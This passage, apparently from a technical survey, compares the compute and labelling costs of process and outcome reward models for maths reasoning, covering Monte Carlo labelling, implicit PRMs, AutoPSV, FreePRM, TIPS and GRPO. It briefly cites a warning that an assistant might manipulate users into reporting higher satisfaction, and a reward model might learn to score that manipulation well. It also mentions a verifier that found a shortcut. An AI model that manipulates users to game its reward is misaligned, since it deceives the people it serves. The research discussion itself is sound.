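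Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the developer wants. Some of those solutions recover from a slip, but others, like the |x| one, are right by luck. A PRM that rejects the lucky ones scores lower on final answers, but it does what a developer worried about trace errors wants. Nearly all published best-of-N comparisons score only the final answer, so they don't measure this benefit.

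A developer who has an answer key can use both kinds of label. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) added outcome supervision to an existing reward model called CRM, and its average best-of-N accuracy on 500 MATH problems rose from 72.1% to 73.4%. The paper's own method for combining step and answer labels reached 74.4%, slightly ahead of a PRM with much more step supervision.

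### Equal compute when choosing an answer

A score-only PRM and an ORM of the same size each read a solution in one pass, so comparing them on the same number of solutions gives them equal compute. Lee and colleagues measured 0.0005 seconds per solution for both. Their generative outcome verifier, which checked each solution ten times, took 0.0571 seconds, over 100 times as long. Its better accuracy in the 14 subjects therefore required much more compute per question.

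Majority voting needs no reward model, so a fair comparison should use the compute this saves to generate more solutions for the vote. In the large OpenAI experiment, the PRM and the policy both came from GPT-4, and reading a solution takes roughly as many FLOPs as writing it. Choosing among 900 solutions with the PRM would thus use about as much compute as a majority vote over 1,800. The paper doesn't make this comparison, but the PRM would probably still lead at large numbers of solutions, since Singhi and colleagues found that majority voting on MATH stops improving at around 128 solutions, though with a much weaker model than GPT-4.

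Running a small verifier adds little compute. In *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on free answer checks and used it to score solutions by a 32-billion-parameter policy. Scoring 32 solutions added 2% to the compute. On the 2025 AIME, a hard American maths competition, majority voting got 66.6%, the verifier's top choice got 60.8%, and a combination of votes and scores got 69.1%. The combination's gain over voting is less than one problem, since the AIME has 30 problems a year, but it also beat voting on three other tests.

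This raises the baseline that a PRM has to beat from an ORM alone, which often loses to voting, to an ORM combined with voting, which needs almost no extra labels or compute. Uesato and colleagues had already combined votes and scores in 2022, and gained about a point of accuracy over taking the highest-scoring solution. Lightman and colleagues tried the same with their PRM and saw no noticeable improvement, perhaps because voting adds little when the verifier is reliable enough.

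But checking the same 32 AIME solutions once with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter generative verifier, took over 50% more compute than writing them. Montgomery and colleagues found that, at equal compute, their lightweight combination did better up to about 2.2 × 10^16 FLOPs per problem, slightly more than it takes to write 32 solutions. Beyond that, extra solutions helped less and generative verification began to do better.

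Besides the MATH result above, Singhi and colleagues found the same crossover with other models and tests. The table gives the compute their generative verifiers needed as a multiple of the compute majority voting needed to reach its best score.

| Policy | Test | Compute to match voting | Compute for a clear gain | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | AIME 2024 | 16 times | 256 times | Nearly double the score |
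| Qwen 7B | MATH | 64 times | 512 times | 5.4% |
| QwQ-32B | AIME 2025 | 4 times | 16 times | 2.5% |
| Llama 70B | MATH | 4 times | 64 times | 1.7% |
| Llama 70B | GPQA (graduate-level science) | Not given | 256 times | 2.5% |

Even when the compute budget is large, most of any extra compute should go to generating new solutions. Under the study's fitted formula for Llama 8B on MATH, the best use of ten times the compute is about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each. The study did not test step-level verifiers, partly because training them requires high-quality step labels.

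A PRM can also guide the search while the policy is generating, by dropping weak partial solutions early. In *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (2025), Chen, Lu and colleagues used the same PRMs throughout, counted the FLOPs of both policy and PRM, and varied how many steps the policy generated between checks. With a strong 7-billion-parameter maths model, checking every third step gave about 88% accuracy on 500 MATH problems, while checking every step gave 87.5% and took four times the compute. More than half the time, the score they profiled changed by less than 1% of its range over two steps, so many of the checks added almost no information.

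Their adaptive version, which chooses the interval to suit the problem and the budget, beat ordinary best-of-N selection by up to 3.6%. This is evidence that scoring unfinished solutions can be worth the compute, but not that step labels are better, because Chen and colleagues did not test a verifier trained on outcome labels, which can also score unfinished solutions. The best interval also depended on the model generating the solutions. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model with no special maths training did best on MATH with a check after every step, but on AIME problems even that model tended to do better with fewer checks once the budget was large enough.

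## What do step labels cost when machines make them?

Step labels made by machines cost much less than those made by people, but still far more than checking the final answer. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) produced step labels using only an answer key and a lot of sampling. Much of the later work tries to make this method cheaper or its labels more accurate.

### How Monte Carlo labelling works

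In Monte Carlo labelling, a model called the completer writes several continuations from each step, and a program checks their final answers. A hard estimate counts the step as correct if at least one continuation reaches the right answer. A soft estimate is the fraction of continuations that do. If two of eight continuations succeed, the hard estimate is 1 and the soft estimate is 0.25.

For their training set, Wang and colleagues sampled 15 solutions per problem from each of two models on GSM8K and MATH. About 440,000 solutions remained after they removed duplicates. A 7-billion-parameter model then completed the solution eight times from each step. Even at five steps per solution, that would be 17.6 million completions.

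The labels did produce a PRM that was useful by the standards of 2023. With a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model as the policy and 256 solutions to choose from per problem, the PRM got 44.5% on 500 MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for an ORM trained on the same solutions and 39.4% for majority voting. Combining each reward model with voting narrowed the gap to 45.2% against 42.0%. With a DeepSeek model as the policy, the same combinations got 48.1% and 47.0%, a difference of five or six problems. Making the PRM's labels took millions of continuations, while the ORM's labels took none.

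### Eighty rollouts and 38.8 times the FLOPs

In *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) give the example of a ten-step solution. Sampling eight continuations from each step takes 80 extra rollouts, while an ORM needs only the original solution and an answer check. They also found that, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, collecting data and training a PRM by the Math-Shepherd method took 38.8 times as many FLOPs as doing the same for an ORM.

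Most of the 80 continuations are shorter than a full solution. One that starts after step 1 has nine steps left to write, while one that starts after step 9 has only one. The average is 4.5 steps, so if all steps are equally long, the 80 continuations contain as much text as 36 full solutions.

The 38.8 is a ratio of total compute, and both totals include sampling the original solution and training a reward model on it. As a rule of thumb, training on a text takes about three times the compute of generating it with a model of the same size. If generating the original solution takes 1 unit of compute, the ORM takes 4 units (1 for the solution and 3 for training) and the PRM takes 40 (1 for the solution, 36 for the rollouts and 3 for training). In this example, 80 extra rollouts bring the PRM's total to ten times the ORM's FLOPs.

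By the same arithmetic, with eight continuations per step, the ratio always equals the number of steps. The measured ratio of 38.8 would fit solutions with many more than ten steps, but Yuan and colleagues do not break it down, and other overheads may have contributed.

Machine labelling is still much cheaper than human labelling. At the half a cent per sampled solution assumed earlier, 36 solutions' worth of text costs 18 cents. The estimate for a human-labelled PRM800K solution was $3.33, about 18 times as much.

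### Why the labels are noisy

A Monte Carlo label measures whether the completer can still reach the right answer from a step, not whether the step is correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes errors in both directions. A wrong step gets a positive label if the completer corrects the mistake, or if the mistake doesn't affect the answer, as in the |x| example. A correct step gets a negative label if the rest of the problem is too hard for the completer. The same step can therefore get different labels from different completers.

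Sampling more continuations doesn't solve this. Suppose the completer recovers from a mistake in 10% of its attempts. The wrong step then gets a positive hard label 34% of the time with four continuations, 57% with eight and 81% with sixteen. A correct step in a hard problem, from which the completer also succeeds 10% of the time, has the same chances. Extra sampling makes both steps more likely to get a positive label, which is right only for the correct step. Soft labels would converge on 0.1 for both.

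Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter completer and four continuations, the hard labels agreed with theirs 86% of the time. Agreement fell as they used more continuations, which they attribute to wrong steps being labelled correct. Soft labels kept getting closer to the human labels, but PRMs trained on hard and soft labels performed about equally well.

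The 86% figure makes machine labels look better than they are, because it comes from a small sample of grade-school problems. Xie and colleagues compared hard labels from seven completers with the human labels in PRM800K, and agreement ranged from 61.0% to 66.5%. Larger completers were not clearly better. Agreement was 63.1% for a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters and 65.5% for a maths model with 1.5 billion.

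Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba's Qwen team tested a stricter rule in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). They raised the number of successes out of eight that a step needed to count as correct, and the PRMs got worse as the threshold rose. A higher threshold rejects more wrong steps, but it presumably rejects even more good steps in difficult problems.

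### Cleaning up the labels

Xie and colleagues tried to reduce the noise in two stages. Before counting successes, they have a language model read each continuation that reached the right answer and look for a later step that explicitly corrects the one being labelled. If it finds one, the continuation no longer counts as a success. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, this raised agreement with the human labels to between 66.7% and 69.3%, depending on the completer. The best result with a 14-billion-parameter judge was 71.0%, so even then the cleaned labels differed from the human ones on 29% of steps.

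The second stage deals with noise during training:

1. Train a PRM on the cleaned labels.
2. Have the PRM score every step in its own training data.
3. Where its score differs from the label by more than a set threshold, replace the label with the score.
4. Train a new PRM on the revised labels, and repeat.

ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score is high only when a model is accurate on both faulty and correct solutions. The PRMs averaged an F1 of 30.4 with ordinary Monte Carlo labels, 44.3 after the judge removed self-corrections, and 57.4 after iterative training.

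The same PRMs improved less at choosing answers. In best-of-8 selection on four maths tests, average accuracy rose from 71.5% with ordinary labels to 75.9% with the full method. Majority voting over the same eight solutions scored 75.8%. The PRM with ordinary labels did worse than a single answer from the policy, which scored 72.7%.

Cleaning the labels takes more compute per solution. The dataset had about a million steps, so sampling eight continuations from each produces roughly 8 million, and the judge has to read every one that succeeded. The developer also trains the PRM several times. But cleaning may reduce the number of solutions needed. Xie and colleagues used 128,000, whereas a PRM that Zhang and colleagues trained on 860,000 solutions with uncleaned Monte Carlo labels scored only 40.1 on ProcessBench. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different solutions and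 completers, but it suggests that generating more noisy labels is often a poor use of compute.

### Sampling from fewer steps

A PRM can learn from labels that stop at the first mistake, so a developer doesn't need to sample from every step. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes OmegaPRM, a method that finds the first mistake by binary search. It takes a solution with a wrong answer and samples continuations from the midpoint. If any continuation reaches the correct answer, the first mistake is probably in the second half, and if all fail, it is probably in the first. The method then repeats the search on that half until one step remains.

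For a solution with M steps and k continuations per check, the number of continuations grows in proportion to k log M, compared with kM for checking every step. With eight continuations per check, a ten-step solution needs at most four checks, or 32 continuations instead of 80. A hundred-step solution needs at most seven checks, or 56 continuations instead of 800, so the method saves the most on long solutions.

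The search assumes that each check is correct. If the completer happens to recover from a mistake in the first half, the search moves to the second half and can never find the real first mistake. In step-by-step labelling, one lucky continuation affects only the label of the step it started from.

OmegaPRM also saves compute by keeping the sampled continuations in a tree and reusing failed ones as the next solutions to search. It prioritises failures that began from a point where most continuations succeeded. These are comparable to the convincing wrong answers that OpenAI showed its labellers, because the policy should have been able to avoid the mistake. Luo and colleagues used this method to collect over 1.5 million step labels without human annotators.

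In *SAPO*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) check only two steps per solution. They point out that labelling 10,000 problems, with ten solutions each and eight steps per solution, takes 800,000 rollouts even at one rollout per step. Eight rollouts per step would bring the total to 6.4 million. Their method first scores every step with the current PRM and uses the step where the score drops most as its guess for the first mistake. The policy then samples rollouts from that step and from the one before it. If the rollouts from the earlier step succeed and those from the later step fail, the method keeps its guess. Otherwise, it corrects the label that was wrong.

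This method took a third to a half of the compute and time needed to label every step, and less than binary search. The measurements used a model with only 0.5 billion parameters, on short maths and coding problems. For solutions with four to six steps, making two checks per solution instead of one per step would save about that much, so the method could save more on longer solutions. But it needs a reasonably good PRM to start with, and the researchers used binary search to label that PRM's first training data.

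### Labels without continuations

A model can also estimate the value of a step without generating any text. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (Lee, Hong and Lee, 2026) describes a method called contrastive pointwise mutual information (CPMI). It measures the probability the labelling model assigns to the known right answer, and to several wrong answers, given the problem with and without the step. The score is how much the step raises the log-probability of the right answer, minus the average rise for the wrong ones.

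For example, suppose a step raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 40% and lowers the probability of one wrong answer from 10% to 5%. The natural logarithms of these probabilities change by +0.69 and −0.69, so the step scores the difference, about 1.39. A step that changes neither probability scores zero.

On a sample of 10,000 solutions, CPMI took 84% less time than Monte Carlo labelling with eight continuations and generated 98% fewer tokens. The time saving is smaller because the model still has to process each step alongside several possible answers, which the count of generated tokens leaves out, so time is the better guide to cost here.

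The faster CPMI labels were no worse for training. On PRMBench, another test of error detection, the PRM scored 58.8 with CPMI labels and 38.8 with Monte Carlo labels on the same solutions. CPMI scores were noisy at the start of a solution, where the model is still far from an answer, so the researchers also tried a hybrid that adds Monte Carlo estimates at the first step. The PRM scored 60.7 with the hybrid labels, which still took 70% less time to make than full Monte Carlo labels.

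CPMI needs an answer key, and its labels also conflate a step's value with its correctness. The step that falsely claims x = −5 would probably score well, because it makes the right answer of 5 more likely.

The table applies each method to a ten-step solution, with eight continuations for every step that it samples from.

| Method | Continuations | Saving against step-by-step Monte Carlo labelling |
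|---|---|---|
| Every step (Math-Shepherd) | 80 | None |
| Binary search (OmegaPRM) | At most 32 | At least 60% of continuations (calculated) |
| Likely first mistake (SAPO) | 16 | Half to two-thirds of FLOPs and time (measured) |
| Likelihoods (CPMI) | 0 | 84% of time (measured) |
| Likelihoods, with Monte Carlo at the first step | 8 | 70% of time (measured) |

With any of these savings, step labels still take more compute than answer checks. If CPMI's 84% saving applied to the entire 38.8-fold difference, a PRM would still take about six times as much compute as an ORM. This estimate is rough because one figure measures time and the other FLOPs, and because saving on labels doesn't reduce the compute needed for training.

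### Most labels add little

Developers may be labelling many more solutions than they need. *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines a public dataset of 565,096 solutions to problems with images, containing 3.17 million labelled steps. At 16 continuations per step, the labels took about 50 million continuations. A PRM trained on a random quarter of the solutions performed fairly close to one trained on all of them.

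The most useful solutions contained both correct and incorrect steps, but they made up only 7.67% of the dataset. A solution in which every step is correct gives the PRM no example of a mistake. The researchers also preferred solutions whose positive labels were reliable, meaning that many of the 16 continuations had succeeded, not just one or two. This fits the Qwen team's finding about thresholds. Relabeling a step with few successes as wrong can be harmful, because the step may be correct, but a developer with plenty of data can leave out the whole solution instead.

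Li and colleagues combined both criteria into a score and kept the best 10% of solutions. With one of their two base models, 50 training steps on this subset matched the results of training on the full dataset and used 95.5% less training compute. The amount of labelling stayed the same, because the score uses the Monte Carlo results for every solution. To reduce labelling too, a developer would have to predict which solutions are worth labelling before sampling from them, as OmegaPRM is designed to do by picking surprising failures.

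### A strong model as the judge

A developer can ask a strong language model to judge each step of a solution instead of sampling continuations. To compare this with Monte Carlo labelling, Zhang and colleagues labelled the same 860,000 solutions both ways, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge, and trained a PRM on each set of labels. They also trained one on 264,000 examples from PRM800K.

| Source of step labels | ProcessBench, average F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
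|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge model | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The human labels gave the best error detection from less than a third as much data, but they covered different solutions, so the gain may not come only from using people instead of machines. The judge and Monte Carlo labels can be compared more fairly, and which works better depends on how hard the problems are. On GSM8K, the Monte Carlo PRM scored 74.0 and the judge-trained PRM 60.9. On Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets, the Monte Carlo PRM scored 19.8 and the judge-trained PRM 36.1. Monte Carlo labels are most reliable on easy problems, because completers seldom fail there from a good step, but those are also the problems for which developers least need labels.

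The three ranked in the opposite order under best-of-8 selection, although none of them beat majority voting, which scored 66.2%. Zhang and colleagues argue that this is because better PRMs reject more solutions that reach a right answer through faulty reasoning. A PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's public labels caught only 3.8% of the mistakes in such solutions, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on human labels. Monte Carlo labels of this kind are therefore a poor choice for a developer who wants to reduce trace error.

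The team got its best results by combining the two machine methods. It kept a solution only if the judge and the Monte Carlo labels agreed on where the first mistake was. That left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions, and a PRM trained on them detected errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels. But the developer has to pay for both kinds of label on every solution, including the ones it discards, so each solution it keeps costs 2.5 times the price of the two labels together.

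Trained on a larger dataset filtered in this way, the team's 7-billion-parameter PRM scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. The judge scored only 61.2 when asked to find the mistakes directly, so the answer key probably contributed information that the judge lacked. The 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 78.3, about twice the 38.9 of an existing Qwen ORM of the same size. But when choosing among eight solutions, the PRM got 69.3% and the ORM got 68.9%. Although the two were not trained on matched data, the step labels seem to have made the PRM much better at detecting errors but hardly any better at choosing solutions.

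### The judge's bill

A judge reads each solution only once, but it is usually a large model and has to write out its verdicts. The paper doesn't give the judge's inference compute, so the next table estimates it for a ten-step solution. The estimate assumes that compute is proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text, and that the judge writes twice as much as it reads.

| Labeller | Text processed, in solution lengths | Parameters (billions) | Relative compute |
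|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, small completer | 36 | 7 | 252 |
| Monte Carlo, large completer | 36 | 72 | 2,592 |
| Large judge | 3 | 72 | 216 |

On these assumptions, the large judge uses about as much compute as Monte Carlo labelling with a small completer, and a twelfth as much as Monte Carlo labelling with a completer of its own size. If the judge reasoned at length and wrote ten times as much as it read, its compute would rise to 792, about three times that of labelling with the small completer.

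The table also leaves out the cost of training the judge. Monte Carlo labelling can use the policy as its own completer and check the results against an answer key. A judge needs no answer key, so it can label proofs and other work that a program can't check, but its labels depend on a skill that someone else has usually paid to develop. When a 72-billion-parameter model labels data for a 7-billion-parameter PRM, the quality of those labels depends on the larger model's ability to recognise mistakes.

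On Omni-MATH, the judge that Zhang and colleagues used correctly located the first mistake in only 36.6% of faulty solutions. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024, did so in 74.8%, so a developer with access to a better judge could have produced better labels. A developer training the strongest model available has no better judge to use and must rely on that model's ability to find mistakes in its own work. The self-correction filter that Xie and colleagues built is less demanding, because its 7-billion-parameter judge only had to detect when a later step retracted an earlier one, and it did this about as well as a judge twice its size.

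## Can step scores be had from outcome labels alone?

DeepMind's 2022 experiments gave an early sign that a reward model can learn to judge steps without step labels. Uesato and colleagues trained their ORM to predict, after every step, whether the final answer would be right. On a validation set of 913 steps, its predictions agreed with human step labels, which it had never seen, 85% of the time, compared with 77% for outcome labels, the kind it had learned from.

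Some of this gap is to be expected, because if a solution goes wrong at step 4, the outcome label counts steps 1 to 3 as failures too, and no model could reliably predict the later mistake from those three steps. But the researchers found similar results for final steps alone, where the ORM is given the whole solution. They suspect that recognising sound steps is easier for the ORM than working out the answer and comparing it with the solution's.

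They also warn that the result may hold only in maths, where a faulty step rarely leads to the right answer. In other domains, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome, for example when an assistant manipulates its users into reporting higher satisfaction. A reward model trained on those reports could learn to give manipulation high scores.

### Step scores from two sets of probabilities

An implicit PRM is a model trained only on outcome labels whose step scores come from a change in how the reward is written. Yuan and colleagues proposed the general version in December 2024. Their reward for a solution y compares the probabilities that two language models give to its text:

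r(y) = β log [π(y) / π_ref(y)]

Here π(y) is the probability that the model being trained writes solution y, π_ref(y) is the same probability for a fixed reference model, usually the model before this training, and β is a constant that sets the scale of the reward. The reward is positive if training has made the solution more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. As with any ORM, an answer check labels each solution right or wrong, and training raises the reward of right solutions and lowers that of wrong ones.

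The probability of a whole solution is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given the steps before it. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum, so the reward splits into one term per step. The terms for steps 1 to t add up to q_t, the value of the solution so far, and the score of step t is q_t − q_(t−1).

This example uses the equation 2x + 3 = 13 again, but the question asks for x + 1. The probabilities below are invented, and β is 1.

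| Step | Reference model | Trained model | Ratio | Step score | Value so far (q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x = 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1.2 | +0.18 | 0.18 |
| so x = −5 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.2 | −1.61 | −1.43 |
| so x + 1 = −4 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 1.1 | +0.10 | −1.33 |

The last value is the reward for the whole solution, and the mistake shows up as the one large drop. If the question had asked for |x|, the solution would have passed the answer check, and the reward would not have penalized step 2.

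Yuan and colleagues prove that q_t is also a kind of average of the final rewards, taken over all the ways the reference model might finish the solution from step t:

q_t = β log E[exp(r(y) / β)]

E is the average over those continuations. The proof works because the unwritten steps cancel out. In the example, the reference model gives x = −5 a probability of 10% after step 1 and all other continuations 90%, while the trained model gives them 2% and 98%. The ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's therefore averages 0.10 × (0.02/0.10) + 0.90 × (0.98/0.90) = 1. The same happens at every later step, so q_t depends only on the steps already written and can be calculated without sampling any continuations.

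This average always lies between the plain mean of the final rewards and their maximum, which correspond to the soft and hard estimates in Monte Carlo labelling. Yuan and colleagues argue that it should therefore be more accurate than either, since hard estimates tend to be too high and soft ones too low. Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a number between two wrong estimates can still be far from the right one. The identity also holds for any two language models, even ones that have learned no maths, so the quality of the step scores depends on how well the outcome training went.

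### What the implicit PRM saved

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues sampled eight solutions to each of about 33,000 maths problems from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and checked the answers. They trained implicit PRMs on these labelled solutions and re-implemented Math-Shepherd on the same problems and solutions. One implicit PRM learned from pairs of right and wrong solutions to the same problem, and another from unpaired solutions. The table gives accuracy on 500 MATH problems when each reward model chose from 64 solutions to each problem.

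| How the answer was chosen | Mistral 7B | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no choice | 9.6% | 44.6% | 63.2% |
| Math-Shepherd, re-implemented | 26.8% | 52.8% | 68.8% |
| Implicit PRM, pairs | 28.8% | 57.0% | 72.2% |
| Implicit PRM, single solutions | 28.0% | 53.0% | 67.2% |

The paper's abstract says its method outperforms Math-Shepherd with "less than 1/38 of the training data". That figure is actually the 38.8-fold difference in FLOPs, since both methods started from the same solutions. The difference is for the version trained on single solutions, which averaged 49.4% against Math-Shepherd's 49.5%. The version trained on pairs beat Math-Shepherd on all three policies, and the paper reports an even larger reduction in FLOPs for it.

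Much of the accuracy came from the starting model. With the starting Llama model's own probabilities as the reward, accuracy averaged 45.8% over all the best-of-N tests, compared with 47.8% for Math-Shepherd and 50.4% for the implicit PRM trained on pairs. Training on about 264,000 outcome-labelled solutions therefore added less than five points.

Yuan and colleagues then trained the pair-based implicit PRM further on Math-Shepherd step labels, but its average didn't improve (50.4% before, 50.1% after). They warn against concluding that step labels are useless, because these labels were noisy and another training method might have used them better. The experiment didn't include human labels, so it doesn't show whether a dataset like PRM800K would have helped.

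The implicit PRM takes more compute to run than an ordinary PRM because two models have to process every solution. Best-of-N selection took about 50% more GPU time, including both generation and scoring, when the policy was Mistral 7B, and 10% more when it was Llama 70B. Dropping the reference model at selection time would remove the extra compute, and the researchers found that this caused little or no loss of accuracy, at least when they started from a model that had already been through preference training.

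A developer can't save money by using one model as both reward model and policy, though, because the implicit PRM trained on pairs solved only 25.8% of the MATH problems itself, down from 45.2% before training.

### Turning outcome scores into step labels

An ordinary ORM can also produce step labels if it scores unfinished solutions. *AutoPSV* (Lu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) trains a verifier on whether final answers are correct, then looks for sudden drops in its confidence between steps. For example, the verifier might give a solution an 80% chance of success after step 1, 76% after step 2 and 30% after step 3. That is a relative fall of 5% at step 2 and about 61% at step 3. With a threshold of 50%, AutoPSV labels step 3 as the first mistake and everything after it as wrong. The researchers then train the verifier further on these labels.

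The labels take little compute to produce. On MATH, AutoPSV processed 273 tokens per solution, just over the length of the solution, while Monte Carlo labelling processed 21,626. On GSM8K the figures were 127 and 2,808. Lu and colleagues also tested whether drops in confidence could reveal calculation errors, and got an F1 score of 0.88. But they defined a calculation error as an equation whose two sides don't match, which a calculator can detect, so the test doesn't cover mistakes in logic.

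The new labels added little when they came from the same problems. After the extra training, the verifier's accuracy in choosing among five Mixtral solutions to GSM8K problems rose from 74.9% to 76.0%, and with two other policies it gained less than a quarter of a point. A new model trained on the AutoPSV labels alone did slightly worse than the outcome-trained verifier with all three policies. This makes sense, because the labels contain only what that verifier had already learned.

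AutoPSV is more useful for problems without an answer key. Lu and colleagues added 7,000 machine-written problems with no reference answers and labelled the solutions with the existing verifier. This raised accuracy on GSM8K by a further 1.6 to 2.1 points, depending on the policy. Neither answer checks nor Monte Carlo labelling would have worked on those problems. A developer who has paid for one set of reference answers may therefore be able to use the resulting verifier to label solutions to other problems, as long as it is accurate on them too.

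*FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) starts from a cruder rule, labelling every step right if the answer is right and every step wrong if the answer is wrong. Many of these labels are false, so the model may divide its probability between "right", "wrong" and a third option, a "buffer" for steps it can't classify. For a step labelled right, training only requires the probabilities of "right" and "buffer" to add up to nearly 1. A model could satisfy this by always choosing the buffer, so training sometimes leaves that option out at random. The final step has no buffer and gets a larger weight because it is most closely tied to the answer.

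FreePRM scored 53.0 at finding mistakes on ProcessBench. PRMs with the same base model scored 28.9 when trained on Math-Shepherd's step labels and 56.5 when trained on PRM800K's human labels. The 3.5-point gap between FreePRM and the PRM800K model depends heavily on problem difficulty. FreePRM was ahead on GSM8K, 74.2 to 68.2, but behind on OlympiadBench, 39.0 to 50.7. Human labels helped most on the olympiad problems, which were also the most expensive to label.

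FreePRM was sensitive to its settings too. In experiments on a fifth of the data, it scored 34.3 with a final-step weight of 1, 49.1 with a weight of 3 and 35.9 with a weight of 5. Sun and colleagues compared these weights on ProcessBench itself, which has step labels, so the method isn't quite free of them. A developer without a step-labelled test set would have had trouble finding the best weight.

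### Choosing answers and finding mistakes

Step scores learned from outcomes work much better for choosing among solutions than for locating errors. Fan, Cong and colleagues provide the clearest evidence in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In September 2026, they re-ran the implicit PRM and AutoPSV on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with up to 197,000 outcome-labelled solutions. For comparison, they trained a PRM on the same base model with SCAN, which cleans up Monte Carlo step labels.

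| Method | Training labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench, average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPSV | Outcome | 67.4% | 45.3 |
| Implicit PRM | Outcome | 68.8% | 41.5 |
| SCAN | Monte Carlo step labels | 69.2% | 61.7 |

Majority voting over the same eight solutions scored 67.8%. The model trained on step labels beat the implicit PRM by 0.4 points at choosing answers and by 20 points at finding mistakes. A reward model can pick good solutions by adding up many weak signals, but to find the first mistake it has to judge a particular step correctly.

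### Judging the steps in order to judge the answer

Fan and colleagues closed the gap without step labels by having the verifier write out its reasoning. Their method, TIPS, trains a generative verifier in four stages:

1. The verifier reads a problem and a solution and reasons about the solution in writing.
2. It gives a label for each step and a verdict on the final answer.
3. A program awards 1 if the verdict matches the answer check and 0 if it doesn't. The step labels have no effect on the reward.
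4. GRPO compares several attempts at the same solution and reinforces everything in the better ones, including their reasoning and step labels.

If careful checking of the steps leads to better verdicts, training will reinforce careful checking. After training on only 3,200 outcome-labelled solutions, a version of Qwen3-4B that reasons at length improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, and the version without extended reasoning improved from 63.8 to 77.7. The long-reasoning version scored well above the PRM trained on PRM800K (56.5), though the latter used an older base model and output only scores. It also scored above GPT-5.4-Instruct, which reached 79.4 without any special training, but below o1-mini (87.9).

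Outcome rewards improved step checking only when the task was to judge somebody else's solution. When the researchers instead trained the second model to solve problems, again with rewards for right answers, its ProcessBench score fell from 63.8 to 62.8, so getting better at maths doesn't explain the improvement.

The paper supports the method with a bound from information theory. Let Z be the written reasoning, Y the true step labels, D the true outcome, and R what the model has worked out before it starts reasoning. P is the share of verdicts that are wrong. Then:

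I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H(P) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information the reasoning gives about the step labels beyond what R contains. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome before any reasoning, H(P) is the uncertainty that corresponds to the verifier's error rate, and H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain even if every step label were known. Suppose H(D | R) is 0.9 bits, H(D | Y, R) is 0.2 bits, and the verifier is wrong 10% of the time, which makes H(P) 0.47 bits. The reasoning must then give at least 0.9 − 0.47 − 0.2 = 0.23 bits of information about the step labels.

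This is a weak guarantee. The outcome is either right or wrong, so the bound can never exceed one bit, while locating the first mistake in a ten-step solution, or finding that there is none, can take about 3.5 bits. The strong ProcessBench results therefore owe more to the models' existing habit of checking solutions step by step than to anything the bound ensures. The bound is more useful as a guide to when the method should fail, and Fan and colleagues examined several such cases:

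- The verifier can guess the outcome without checking the steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly got better at verdicts, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. The researchers think it had found a shortcut.
- Training doesn't improve the verdicts. When they removed the written reasoning and asked only for labels, verdicts got worse and the ProcessBench score rose by 0.7 points, against 13.9 with reasoning.
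- The steps don't determine the outcome. An agent can fail because it never took a necessary action, although nothing it did was wrong. On a test of agents' mistakes, TIPS raised accuracy at finding the first error by only 2.5 to 5.4 points, and the best result was 49.1%.

The last condition is close to the warning Uesato and colleagues gave in 2022. It also covers lucky answers in maths. In the |x| solution, a verifier earns the same reward for marking the final answer right whether or not it detects the false x = −5. It loses the reward if it marks the answer wrong because of that mistake.

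### The step rewards inside GRPO

A policy trained with GRPO on answer checks alone still receives a form of step reward. Sullivan and Koller prove in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) that, under mild assumptions, this training is equivalent to training with a Monte Carlo PRM. When several rollouts in a group begin with the same text, the implicit step reward for that text is the average outcome reward of the rollouts that share it.

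Suppose a group has four rollouts. Three begin with "2x = 10", and two of those reach the right answer. The fourth begins with "2x = 16" and fails. The group's average reward is 0.5, so leaving aside GRPO's usual rescaling, each success gets +0.5 and each failure gets −0.5. The shared first step therefore receives +0.5 twice and −0.5 once, for a total of +0.5. A Monte Carlo PRM would estimate the value of that step at 2/3, because two of its three continuations succeeded. That is 1/6 above the group average, which also adds up to +0.5 over the three rollouts.

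In the example, the size of the update also depends on how many rollouts happen to share a step, which may be a problem. Sullivan and Koller identify a flaw in GRPO that arises when steps and rewards are unevenly distributed across the group, and that can hinder both exploring new solutions and exploiting good ones. They report that a corrected version, λ-GRPO, performs better and peaks sooner, with a negligible effect on training time and cost.

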